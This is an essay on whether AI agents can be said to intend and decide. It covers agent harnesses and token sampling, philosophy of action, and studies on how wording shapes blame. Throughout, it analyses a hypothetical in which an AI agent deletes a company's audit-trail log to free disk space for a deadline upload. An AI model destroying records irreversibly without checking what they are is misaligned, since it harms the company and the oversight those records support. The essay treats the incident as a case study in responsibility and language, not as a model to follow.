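# Whether AI systems can be said to intend, decide and act

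## How a request to an AI agent becomes an act

Whether AI systems can intend, decide and act is a question both for engineering and for the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen. When a company writes that an AI system "decided" to do something, it attributes a choice to the system. A trained network, a lot of ordinary software and usually several people are involved, and readers cannot judge whether the company's claim is true without knowing which of them did what.

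Suppose a company asks an AI agent to upload a report from one of its servers by noon. The server's disk is full, so the agent deletes an old log to make room and uploads the report in time. The log turns out to be the company's audit trail, the record of who changed what on its systems. The incident report says "the AI decided to delete the audit trail".

The audit trail is indisputably gone because of text that an AI model produced. To judge the rest of that sentence, we need to know how a model's text can lead to a file being deleted, and what people commit themselves to when they call something a decision or an intention.

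### From the request to the deletion

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness working in a loop to complete a task. The model is the trained network that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its input, checks its requests and executes them. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works. In the disk case, the server is the environment. Engineers use the name "AI agent" for the combination of model and harness, but the name does not settle whether that combination is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

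Liu also contrasts this arrangement with the older agentic workflow, in which a developer writes out the order of the steps and calls the model at fixed points. With a harness, the developer writes only the conditions under which the model's output may set the order. So nobody at the company wrote a rule for deleting old logs when the disk fills up. People probably say the agent "decided" to delete them in large part because the step came from something other than a person's choice.

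The loop starts before the model does anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes the sequence for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and when to ask the user for approval, and the location of the agent's working folder. It adds the user's message last, so "Upload the report by noon" reaches the model at the end of a long text that other people wrote. A strict observer, who reports only what the record supports, cannot yet attribute anything to the model, because so far a person has made a request and the harness has assembled a prompt.

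Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model computes, for every token in that vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A sampling procedure picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. If *c* is the prompt and *x₁ … xₙ* the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

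P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model has produced a command to delete a file, except for the file's name. With made-up figures, it might give a probability of 0.7 to the first token of the old log's name, 0.2 to the first token of a temporary folder's name, and 0.1 to everything else. On most runs the procedure picks the log. On about one run in five, with exactly the same input, it would pick the temporary folder, and the company might still have its audit trail. Operators can remove this element of chance by setting the procedure to take the most likely token every time.

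The observer can now write "selected", which means only that one of the possible outputs was picked, by whatever mechanism. A throw of weighted dice would also count. Even "the model selected" is a little loose, since the model supplied the probabilities and a separate piece of code made the draw. Selecting a string of text also differs from selecting an operation. If a deletion command was twenty tokens long and each token had a probability of 0.95, that exact string had only about a 36% chance of appearing. But other strings would have deleted the same file, using a longer path or another option, so the deletion was more probable than any one way of writing it.

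Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it token by token, just as they generate the answer. In the disk case, the model might write that the disk is full, the old log is the largest file, and removing it will free enough space. Later tokens depend on this line because the model computes their probabilities from text that now includes it. Researchers disagree about how much the line reveals about what produced the later tokens.

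To change anything outside the text, a model has to produce a tool call, which is structured text requesting an operation that the harness may execute. *Handle tool calls*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, lists the parts of a call: an identifier, the name of the tool and the input for it. Here the tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and the input is the line that removes the log. Training makes the model produce this format reliably. Anthropic's *How tool use works* reports that the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of common tools such as the shell.

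At this point the disk is still full and the log is still on it. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." An observer would say that the model has prepared the act, meaning that it has produced everything the act needs except its execution, as with a finished email in a drafts folder.

Next the harness reads the call and applies any rules its developers gave it. The rules may forbid deletions, confine them to certain folders, or hold the call until a person approves it, which raises the question of how much of the act belongs to that person. The rules may also not cover every tool. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox that limits what a command can touch covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. In the disk case, the company has allowed shell commands in the log folder, so the harness runs the call.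 This step is execution, when the world outside the model changes and the observer can first write that something *did* something to the disk. Strictly speaking, the harness and the server's operating system did it together. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation and the customer's application only reads the result, but execution still happens outside the model.

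The harness then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call. In the disk case, the cycle runs five times.

| Pass | What the model's output requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | An error: no space for the temporary copy that the upload needs |
| 2 | List the largest files, with their dates | A list with an old log at the top |
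| 3 | Delete the old log | No error |
| 4 | Upload the report | Confirmation |
| 5 | Nothing; the output is a message telling the user that the report is uploaded | The loop ends |

Nothing in the list from the second pass identifies the log as the audit trail.

The remaining verb, "decide", means to settle an open question about what to do, in a way that then guides later steps. The third pass alone cannot show a decision, because the same command could have been produced by chance. The sequence of passes is better evidence. The error in the first pass raised the question of how to find room, and the list in the second supplied possible answers. After the deletion, the output went straight back to the upload, with no further search for space. An observer can report that from the third pass on, the outputs ran as they would if something had settled the question, but people disagree about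 whether anything had.

Codex sends the entire history with every request, according to Bolin, so the server does not have to remember the previous one. Anything from the third pass that guides the fourth is there because the harness sent it, either as text or as an encrypted record of the model's earlier reasoning. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. A person who makes a plan usually still has it five minutes later without anyone reading it back to her. One can see the agent's reliance on the harness as a deep difference from human planning, or as an unusual kind of memory.

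Engineers who know all this still use verbs like "decide". Bolin writes that an agent "could decide to make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn", and Anthropic writes that Claude "determines when and how to call" its tools. These remarks do not establish that models literally decide, since people who build machines have long talked about them this way, and using one verb for many steps is convenient. Whether the remarks are only shorthand depends on what deciding and intending are.

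### What an intention is

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something. An administrator's belief that the disk is full has intentionality because it is about the disk, but it doesn't commit her to doing anything. An intention, such as her intention to upload the report, commits her to doing something and guides what she does next. Intentions also have intentionality, since they are about what the person is going to do, but so do beliefs and perceptions. Because the adjective "intentional" can refer to either intentionality or intention, someone who argues that a model has "intentional states" may have shown only that something inside it is about disks and files.

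The main theories of intention were developed with people in mind, so they are easiest to apply to a case where this administrator does exactly what the agent did, in the same order and with the same information.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three uses of the word. When the administrator says "I'm going to upload the report before noon", she expresses an intention for the future, which she can have without doing anything about it. When she later deletes the log to make room, making room is the intention with which she acts. She also deletes the log intentionally, rather than by catching the key with her sleeve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the principal task of the philosophy of intention is to find what unites the three. The incident report is unclear about all three. Its phrase "decided to delete the audit trail" could mean that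 the system had planned the deletion beforehand, that destroying the trail served some purpose, or only that the deletion was not a slip.

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. The question does not apply when the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". She added that one action has many true descriptions, and that a person may know what she is doing under some of them but not others. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, and thereby works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. When he does all this on purpose, the descriptions form a series in which each later one gives the intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe.

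The administrator's morning has the same order. If we ask why she is typing the command, the answer is that she wants to delete the old log. She is deleting the log to make room on the disk, and she wants the room so that she can upload the report by noon. Each of these phrases is an act description, one of several true ways of saying what she did. "Deleting the audit trail" is equally true, but it doesn't belong in the series, because if a colleague asks her why she deleted the audit trail, she will say she didn't know she had.

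This has a consequence for the incident report that does not depend on any view about machines. The administrator decided to delete the log, and the log was the audit trail. It does not follow that she decided to delete the audit trail, any more than a man who marries a woman who is secretly a spy has decided to marry a spy. Words such as "decided" and "intended" are sensitive to the description that comes after them, while "deleted" is not. So the sentence in the incident report would mislead even if its subject were a human being with a full set of intentions. (Had she known what the log was and deleted it anyway, caring only about the upload, the case would be harder, and philosophers divide over it.)

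Anscombe also held that a person knows her own intentional actions "without looking to see", as the administrator does. She called this practical knowledge, and explained it with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be identical. As Thompson (1998) describes it in *Intention*, when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the contents of the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

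The disk case includes both kinds of list. The file listing from the second pass is like the detective's, because if it doesn't match the disk, the listing is wrong. A line in the chain of thought such as "remove the log, then upload" would be like the shopper's if later passes changed the disk to match it. Anscombe also discussed someone who directs a project he cannot see, and asked how his knowledge of what is going on can be knowledge if his orders are not carried out. A model that sends commands and never touches the disk is in a similar position, at least outwardly. But this resemblance does not establish that the model knows what it is doing, because it may only be producing text that a knowing person could have written.

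Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any further feature that the action has at the time, and she tied the word "intentional" to a form of description of events. The most influential rival view puts more weight on what goes on inside the person. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes", Donald Davidson argued that an action is behaviour that the agent's reasons cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he analysed a "primary reason" as a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain feature, together with the belief that this action has it. The administrator wants to free some space and believes that deleting the log will do so, and the want and the belief together make her press the key. Causation matters because people often have more than one reason available. The administrator may also have wanted to tidy the log folder for months,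 but if that wish played no part in making her press the key, it was not her reason for deleting the log this morning.

Davidson soon ran into a problem that still has no generally accepted solution: reasons can cause the right movement in the wrong way. For example, the administrator's wish to delete the log might make her so nervous that her hand jerks and hits the key. Her reasons would then have caused the deletion, but she would not have deleted the log intentionally. Davidson's followers therefore have to say that the reasons must cause the behaviour "in the right way", and explain what that means. Some philosophers think this can be done, and others think it is hopeless. Anyone who applies the theory to an AI agent has the same problem. They must show that the network has states resembling wanting and believing, and that these states affect the output in the right way.

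Davidson later conceded that his first account left out intentions formed before there is any behaviour for reasons to explain. A person can intend to write a book review, for example, before she has opened the book. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman distinguishes future-directed intentions, such as intending to start a car later today, from present-directed ones, such as intending to start it now. He built his theory around future-directed intentions, and asked what they do for a person between forming them and acting on them.

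On Bratman's account, an intention has several functions. First, it settles whether to act. Once the administrator intends to upload the report from this server, she stops weighing whether to do it unless something new comes up. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes an intention as storing the result of earlier deliberation, so that a plan made at one time connects with actions at a later one. The plan can be sketchy. At nine o'clock the administrator has not thought about the log. The intention then sets her problems about means. A full disk is her problem at twenty to twelve only because she intends the upload. The intention also rules out rival options, so she does not consider restarting the server at ten to twelve. Finally, it leads her to track whether she has succeeded, so she checks that the file has arrived and tries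 again if it has not. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes the last three of these functions in its list of intention's functional roles, following Bratman and two computer scientists who built on his work.

A desire alone plays none of these roles. The administrator may want both to upload the report and to restart the server, but Bratman argues that she cannot sensibly intend both when she knows that one prevents the other. However, his roles describe intentions that work as plans, and people do many things intentionally without planning them, such as waving to a friend across the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related objection, that Bratman's theory does not explain why acting for a reason should involve plans. So a system in which nothing played these roles might still pass another test for acting intentionally.

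Computer scientists could borrow Bratman's definition of intention because it describes the roles an intention plays. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) puts these roles into a formal system that states when an agent may drop a goal. It offers the principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. An engineer who builds a program to such a specification knows that the roles are there because she put them in. If a language model has states that play these roles, it acquired them in training rather than from an engineer's code, so people have to look for them from outside by changing the circumstances and watching the outputs. For instance, they can check whether the model tries again to find room after a deletion fails, and whether it stops trying once the report is up.

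## How one verb stands for many steps

The incident report's phrase "decided to delete" covers a failed upload, a file listing, a permission from the company and a piece of software that ran the command. Using one verb for many steps without stating them is compression. Nobody could write an incident report without it, but English has several ways to compress, and they lead readers to assume different things about the missing steps.

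### How far a verb can stretch

The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out in his 1965 essay "Action and Responsibility" that we can describe an act so that the description includes its consequences. If Peter opens a door and this startles Paul, we can say that Peter opened the door and thereby caused Paul to be startled, or just that Peter startled Paul. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze the description of an act down to a bodily movement or stretch it to include much of what followed.

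Suppose again that an administrator did what the agent did. She pressed some keys, deleted a log, destroyed the audit trail and, if a regulator later fines the company for the gap in its records, cost the company the fine. All of this is true of her whatever she knew at the time. "Decided" doesn't work this way, because a man who unknowingly married a spy didn't decide to marry a spy. The incident report therefore uses "decided" with a description extended to include consequences, when the verb fits only a shorter one.

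How much people include when they describe an action may depend on how things turned out. According to a July 2026 notice on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joseph Ulatowski's book *The Identities of Action* links how people individuate actions to their value judgements about the consequences. If the log had contained nothing of interest, the company would probably have written that the AI cleared some space, or written nothing at all.

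In "Agency" (1971), Davidson treated the accordion effect as a mark of agents. If a man swings a bat and hits a ball that breaks a window, we say that the man broke the window, but not that the bat did. By this test, people already talk about AI agents much as they talk about each other, since "the AI deleted the log" leaves out the harness and the operating system. But the test isn't very strict. We also say that a storm closed the schools, though head teachers closed them and nobody thinks of the storm as an agent. So the way people talk is weak evidence of what they believe about an AI system, and no evidence of what the system is.

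Linguists have studied how one verb can cover several steps by comparing pairs such as "killed" and "caused to die". "Kill", "break" and "sink" are lexical causatives, which combine a cause and its result in one verb. "Cause to die" and "make sink" are periphrastic causatives, which express the two separately. *Direct Causation* notes that the lexical form entails the periphrastic one but not the reverse, so someone can cause Bill to die without killing him. In Jerry Fodor's (1970) example, John can cause Bill to die on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday, but it sounds wrong to say that John killed Bill on Sunday by stabbing him on Saturday.

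Because the short form, "deleted", can take only one time, it also limits who can be its subject. Suppose the company allowed shell commands in the log folder in March, and the log disappeared in June. We can say that the company caused the log's deletion in June by allowing the commands in March, but we wouldn't say that it deleted the log in June by allowing them in March. A writer who wants to use "deleted" therefore needs a subject close to the event, and the AI agent is the closest one that most readers have heard of.

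People seem to prefer a single verb when the subject acts on the object directly. In *What Language Might Tell Us About the Perception of Cause*, Wolff and Gentner (1996) showed 20 students animations in which one marble rolled into a second, which then rolled into a third. The students chose between a short sentence with a made-up verb, such as "The blue marble fendled the green marble", and a longer one, such as "The blue marble made the green marble fendle". When the two marbles in the sentence had touched, the students chose the short form 78% of the time. When another marble had come between them, they chose the short form 8% of the time and the long form 63% of the time, so they usually still saw a causal link. The students were also more likely to count what happened as a single event when the marbles had touched, though they did so in only 24% of cases, compared with 3% when another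 marble had come between them.

People say that a model deleted a file even though the model never touches the disk, so contact can't be the whole rule. Wolff and Gentner pointed to exceptions in ordinary English, such as "The landlord evicted the tenants". They suggested that a person can stand in for a whole chain of events, either because the person's intention connects the two ends or because the chain starts with the person. It sounds natural to say that an assassin wounded a president with two bullets, but odd to say that a rifle did. In a second experiment, where a hand replaced the first marble, factors other than contact guided the students' choices.

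In Phillip Wolff's 2003 experiments, people again preferred the long form when something else operated between the causer and the thing affected. Wolff argued for a more exact rule, that only another cause counts as coming between them, not something that merely enables the result. Whether "the AI deleted the log" sounds natural then depends on whether we see the harness as a cause or an enabling condition. The harness ran the command because its rules allowed it, so most speakers would presumably see it as an enabling condition, like an unlocked door. If an employee had read and approved the command, the short form would sound less natural. Some of this may be specific to English. *Causers in English, Korean, and Chinese and the individuation of events* (2009) reports that differences in how languages treat causers may affect how many events people see in the same animation.

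The verb "decide" also carries an assumption about time. In "Verbs and Times" (1957), the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes. States, such as knowing, last. Activities, such as running, go on without a set end, while accomplishments, such as writing a letter, go on until they reach one. Achievements, such as reaching a summit, happen at a moment. One way to tell accomplishments from achievements is that we ask how long it took someone to write a letter, but at what time she reached the summit.

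"Decide" behaves mostly like an achievement, something that happens at a moment. If the administrator says that she was deciding for ten minutes, she is describing the thinking that came first, and she may never have reached a decision. If someone interrupts her halfway through writing a letter, however, half a letter exists. A model's output is more like the letter, since after ten tokens of a twenty-token command, half the command exists. A writer who reports that the model wrote a command to delete the log is describing a process that the record shows, but one who uses "decided" is also claiming that the question was settled at some moment. The server's records show only when the command was executed, and if there was a decision, it came earlier.

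### What the incident report leaves out

The sentence "the AI decided to delete the audit trail" has at least four gaps.

| What is missing | In the disk case | What a reader may assume |
|---|---|---|
| The stages | A failed upload, a file listing, the deletion and a second upload | The deletion was the whole episode |
| The other contributors | The person who set the noon deadline, the people who allowed shell commands in the log folder, and the harness and operating system that carried out the command | The AI acted alone |
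| The moment of settling | A series of outputs from which people have to infer when, or whether, anything settled the question | There was a clear moment of choice before the deletion |
| The description under which the deletion was aimed at | An old log that took up a lot of space | The audit trail was the target |

The last gap is the easiest to close. "The AI decided to delete an old log, which turned out to be the audit trail" is only a few words longer, and a reader would no longer suspect an attempt to destroy evidence. Naming the contributors takes more space, and a company has an obvious motive to leave them out. A headline saying that the AI had "gone rogue" would omit even more and add a judgement about the system's loyalties.

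Reports about people also leave out steps. "The administrator deleted the audit trail" leaves out the deadline, the error message, the file listing, her nerves and fingers, and the operating system. "The government decided to raise the tax" leaves out hundreds of people and perhaps a year of meetings. If leaving out steps made a sentence false, hardly any sentence about an action would be true. Someone who objects to "the AI decided" because many steps lie behind it has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the administrator.

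One reply is that listeners fill the gaps with what they know about people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this habit may arise because our own mental life is the most readily available model for interpreting anything else, and because attributing states like our own to others helps a social species anticipate what they will do. When we read that the administrator decided to delete a file, we make several assumptions without noticing, and most are usually right. We assume that she had some idea what the file was, that she remembers deleting it, that she would probably do the same again in the same situation, and that she will be more careful if her manager speaks to her about it.

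Some of these assumptions fail for the AI agent. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, a rerun with exactly the same input would pick the temporary folder instead of the log about one time in five. The agent's later steps depend on the history that the harness sends, so a reprimand typed into one conversation need not affect the next one unless someone stores it. Readers may also assume too much about what the system took into account. An administrator who can find the largest files and free up a disk in a minute usually knows that companies must keep certain logs, and would look before deleting one. We infer what she understands from what she does well. Freire and colleagues, writing about moral competence, consider this inference from performance to competence problematic for language models. A model might write an excellent paragraph about audit trails when asked, and still produce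 a command that deletes one when nobody has mentioned them.

The reply identifies a real difference, but it doesn't show that "decided" is the wrong word. A reader who assumes that the agent deleted the log for the sake of the upload will expect it to stop deleting files once the report is uploaded, and that is what happened. Readers can also fill the gaps wrongly when the subject is a person, since an administrator may delete a file out of habit and be unable to explain why. Readers have also learned to fill the gaps differently for different subjects. When they read that a government decided something, they think of votes and ministers, not of how one person felt that day. They could learn to do the same for AI agents, as many engineers have. How misleading the verb is therefore depends on what its readers already know, which experiments can investigate.

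### How wording affects readers

Most of the evidence concerns people who cause accidents. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith, whose napkin starts a fire in a restaurant. About half of them read agentive sentences, which made her the subject of a verb with an object, as in "she toppled the candle". The rest read non-agentive ones, such as "the candle toppled". Both versions described the same events with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read the agentive version rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on average, while the others rated it at 4.01. The agentive group also wanted her to pay an average of $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 in the non-agentive group.

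In a second study, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as low, middling or high. The panel's rating had the larger effect, with the average payment rising from $426 after a low rating to $974 after a high one. But the agentive wording still added $153 on average, and the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on the panel's rating.

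Their third study used an event nearly everyone knew, the 2004 Super Bowl performance at which Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume. Some of the 589 online participants read that he "tore part of the bodice" and others that "part of the bodice tore". The first group assigned him 39% of the blame and proposed an average fine of about $88,800, while the second assigned him 30% and proposed $58,000. Many participants also watched a video of the moment before or after reading, and the wording affected them much as it affected those who only read. This suggests that attaching the full record of an agent's steps to an incident report may not cancel the impression made by the summary.

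Later work has mostly supported these findings in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the restaurant studies with a large sample of native English speakers in the United States and got the same results. Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and did not affect the fine. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also found that wording affected blame and liability, and these effects did not differ significantly with the race of the person in the story.

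Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this, but it cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts. Fausey and Boroditsky found that in killing cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, 65% ended in a guilty verdict when the record contained "killed", against 56% when it contained "died". But witnesses may have said "killed" more often when the defendant had done it. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, analysed more than 22,000 accounts posted to a forum whose users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers judged to be in the wrong differed from the others in how often they used the passive about themselves, and in how often they appeared as the one acting or the one acted upon. But writers who know they are in the wrong may choose their grammar accordingly.

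The wording doesn't necessarily trick people. Fausey and Boroditsky note that two descriptions of the same event often don't carry the same information, because readers can ask why the writer chose one of them. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants who watched an event and then described it were more likely to use agentive verbs if they thought the outcome was intentional. So readers who take an agentive verb as a sign that the writer saw intention are often right about the writer. But the incident report's writer may have chosen the verb for brevity, while readers take it as the result of an investigation.

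These experiments also compare "she toppled it" with "it toppled", not with "she decided to topple it", so they don't measure what "decided" adds. Strictly speaking, they apply to the choice between "the AI deleted the audit trail" and "the audit trail disappeared", and suggest that readers will blame whoever is the subject of "deleted". All the protagonists were people, who can pay fines, rather than AI systems.

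Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, studied how people read texts about AI, using a judgement task and eye-tracking, which records readers' eye movements. After agentive wording, participants with little experience of AI assigned more responsibility to the AI system, and all participants, whatever their experience, assigned less to the company that had made it. Experience seems to have protected readers only against the first effect. The second is therefore more worrying for the incident report, because most engineers would say that they know perfectly well what "decided" is short for. Petersen cites Bigman and colleagues (2023) to argue that seeing an AI system as an agent can also make people less outraged when it discriminates.

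In a corpus study that Iowa State University publicised in 2026, Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched a very large collection of English-language news for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject. Such pairings were infrequent, and many were not really anthropomorphic. "AI needs a lot of data" no more attributes a mind to the system than "the car needs petrol" does to the car. Counting mental verbs can therefore exaggerate how often writers treat AI as an agent, but it can also miss cases such as "the AI deleted the audit trail", which has no mental verb and still assigns the act to the system.

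### Whether to replace the verbs

Complaints about such language are about as old as the programs it describes. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped to produce. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove. McDermott said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Bender and Inie (2026) revive this argument in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*.

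McDermott's advice can be used to test the incident report. If we replace "decided" with a meaningless label, the company has to show what happened that justifies the word. It could show that the outputs after the deletion went straight back to the upload, but not that anything singled out the audit trail. The test doesn't ban the verb, since a researcher who passes it may go back to calling the loop UNDERSTAND.

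Bender and Inie go further. They object to verbs of thinking and to verbs for failures of thinking, because something that "ignores" an instruction could presumably have paid attention to it. They object to verbs of communication, such as "told" and "lied". They also object to sentences that make the system the actor, such as "the model creates realistic video", because these hide the people who build and use it. By this standard, "the AI deleted the log" is no better than "the AI decided to delete it". They recommend describing what people use a system to do, often with its input and output. The incident report might then read, "The company used a language model to generate commands for its server, and one of the commands deleted the audit trail."

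This version puts the company back into the sentence, which is a gain if Petersen's finding holds up. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the corresponding case for law, arguing that a phrase such as "AI makes a decision" conflates generating an output with deciding to use it, and that people select the training data, objectives and thresholds. It concludes that legislators should write that systems "score" or "rank", and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts that have legal or material effects. They should also name both the firm that developed a system and the firm that deploys it.

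The rule works well for a system that scores loan applications, because a bank then decides what to do with the scores. It is harder to apply to the disk case, because the harness ran the deletion command automatically, without anyone at the company reviewing and approving it. The nearest human decision was to allow shell commands in the log folder, and whoever made it wasn't thinking about this log. If only people and institutions can decide, nobody decided to delete the log. That may be the correct description, and an investigator might find it more useful than the original. But it leaves no convenient word for how the agent's outputs determined which of several possible files was deleted.

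Naming the company can also be inaccurate. When ChatGPT apologised in 2023 for being unable to help with a request, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested telling users instead that OpenAI had built GPT-4 not to answer such requests, according to a New York Times report cited by FlowingData. That message is clearer about responsibility, but it would be false if the model had refused a harmless request by accident, because OpenAI would not have designed it to do that. Similarly, nobody designed the agent to delete audit trails. A company can be responsible for a result it neither wanted nor foresaw, and it is inaccurate to express that responsibility by saying the company intended the result.

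The suggested replacements also stand for many steps. "Generated a command" covers the prompt that other people wrote, twenty rounds of computing probabilities and picking a token, and any reasoning text that came first. Like "decided", it leaves out the harness, and readers may not notice that generating a command is different from running it. "Optimise", which Brookings recommends, also leaves open what the system is optimising and who chose it. Every short verb leaves out steps, so it makes more sense to compare verbs by what readers will assume about the missing steps, and whether those assumptions are true, than by how many steps are missing.

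Defenders of mental verbs add that replacing them often makes a system's behavior harder to predict. *Are you anthropomorphizing AI* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, warns against anthropomorphism but grants that words like "know" and "infer" help people write prompts, anticipate what a system will do and describe its errors. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is usually easier to predict by saying that the program wants to protect its queen than by describing its circuits.

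Suppose the harness had blocked the deletion. Someone who knew only that the model had generated a deletion command could predict little about what would happen next. Someone who knew that the agent was trying to make room for the upload would expect it to look for another file to delete, or for a way to upload without a temporary copy. But anyone who believed the incident report would expect the agent to try again to destroy the audit trail, and might waste time guarding the backups.

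## The case that AI systems have intentions

Almost everyone grants that attributing intentions to an AI agent can help people predict what it will do. Some philosophers hold that an attribution that predicts and explains behaviour well enough is also true. Others want to find a state inside the model that functions as an intention. A third group doubts that there is a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI agent has intentions.

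The first two views differ over a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Anyone who thinks that intentions are a matter of behaviour has some reason to credit the machine with them, but those who look for the right internal states will say that it has none. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models don't work like Block's machine, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

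### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent.

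Dennett described the intentional stance as a procedure. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best achieve what it wants if those beliefs were true. After the agent's second pass, an observer using this procedure would say the agent believes the disk is full and an old log takes up a lot of space, because its input contains the error message and the file listing. She would say it wants the report uploaded by noon, because the user asked for that. She would predict that it will remove something large and old, then retry the upload. But nothing in the agent's input gives her reason to think it aims to destroy the audit trail, so an interpretationist can reject the incident report's wording while accepting that the agent had intentions.

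One might suspect that all this is a useful fiction. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found it. The description may also get some items wrong. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps that the agent took on various jobs, and each step was one of eight kinds of request. Listing them takes three bits per step, or 3,000 bits. Now suppose that "it is trying to finish the user's job" lets her predict the right kind of request 90% of the time. She then needs to record only where the prediction failed and what happened instead, which takes about

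−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 7 ≈ 0.75 bits per step,

or 750 bits in all, plus a few hundred for the attribution itself. The figures are made up, and they leave out a cost, since whoever reads the short description must already know how someone who is trying to finish a job behaves. But that knowledge works for every agent and every job, so its cost for any one of them is small.

Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour atom by atom and had never thought of attributing beliefs to people. He argued that they would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker places an order, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, someone who calculated every probability in the network could predict the exact command that deleted the log without noticing that the agent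 would probably have reached the upload another way if that command had failed.

The standard objection is that the intentional stance also fits thermostats. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is cold, wants it to be 20 degrees and turns on the heating for that reason, and we will nearly always predict correctly what it does. If this kind of prediction is enough to show intention, saying that an AI agent has intentions tells us very little. Some of the view's defenders accept the example. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can have beliefs, and Dennett thought there was no sharp line between a thermostat and a system that really represents the world.

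A better reply is to compare explanations that attribute intentions with the alternatives. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give three criteria for a good explanation of behaviour. It should predict accurately, do so in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it fails the second criterion, because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by watching it fall. Explaining a thermostat's behaviour by a belief and a desire works better, but "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" is just as easy to use and at least as accurate, so the belief and the desire add nothing.

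No rule that short can predict what the disk agent will do. "Delete the largest old file when the disk is full" fits the third pass, but it doesn't predict the upload that followed, or what the agent would do if it were not allowed to delete anything. A complete explanation in terms of the network's weights would cover all of this, but nobody could work through it fast enough to make a useful prediction. It also matters that the state attributed to the agent is an intention. Even if a thermostat has beliefs, it has almost nothing that plays the roles Bratman gave to intentions, because it never has to settle which of two things to do or find a means to an end.

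This reply has an awkward consequence. If what a system intends depends on which explanations are easy to use, then a being that could calculate in its head with the model's weights might have no reason to attribute intentions to the agent, or perhaps to us. Dennett would say that the pattern is there whether or not anyone needs it. Lederman and Mahowald argue more modestly that better knowledge of a model's internals is unlikely to yield explanations that are as easy to use, just as neuroscience has not replaced talk of what people want.

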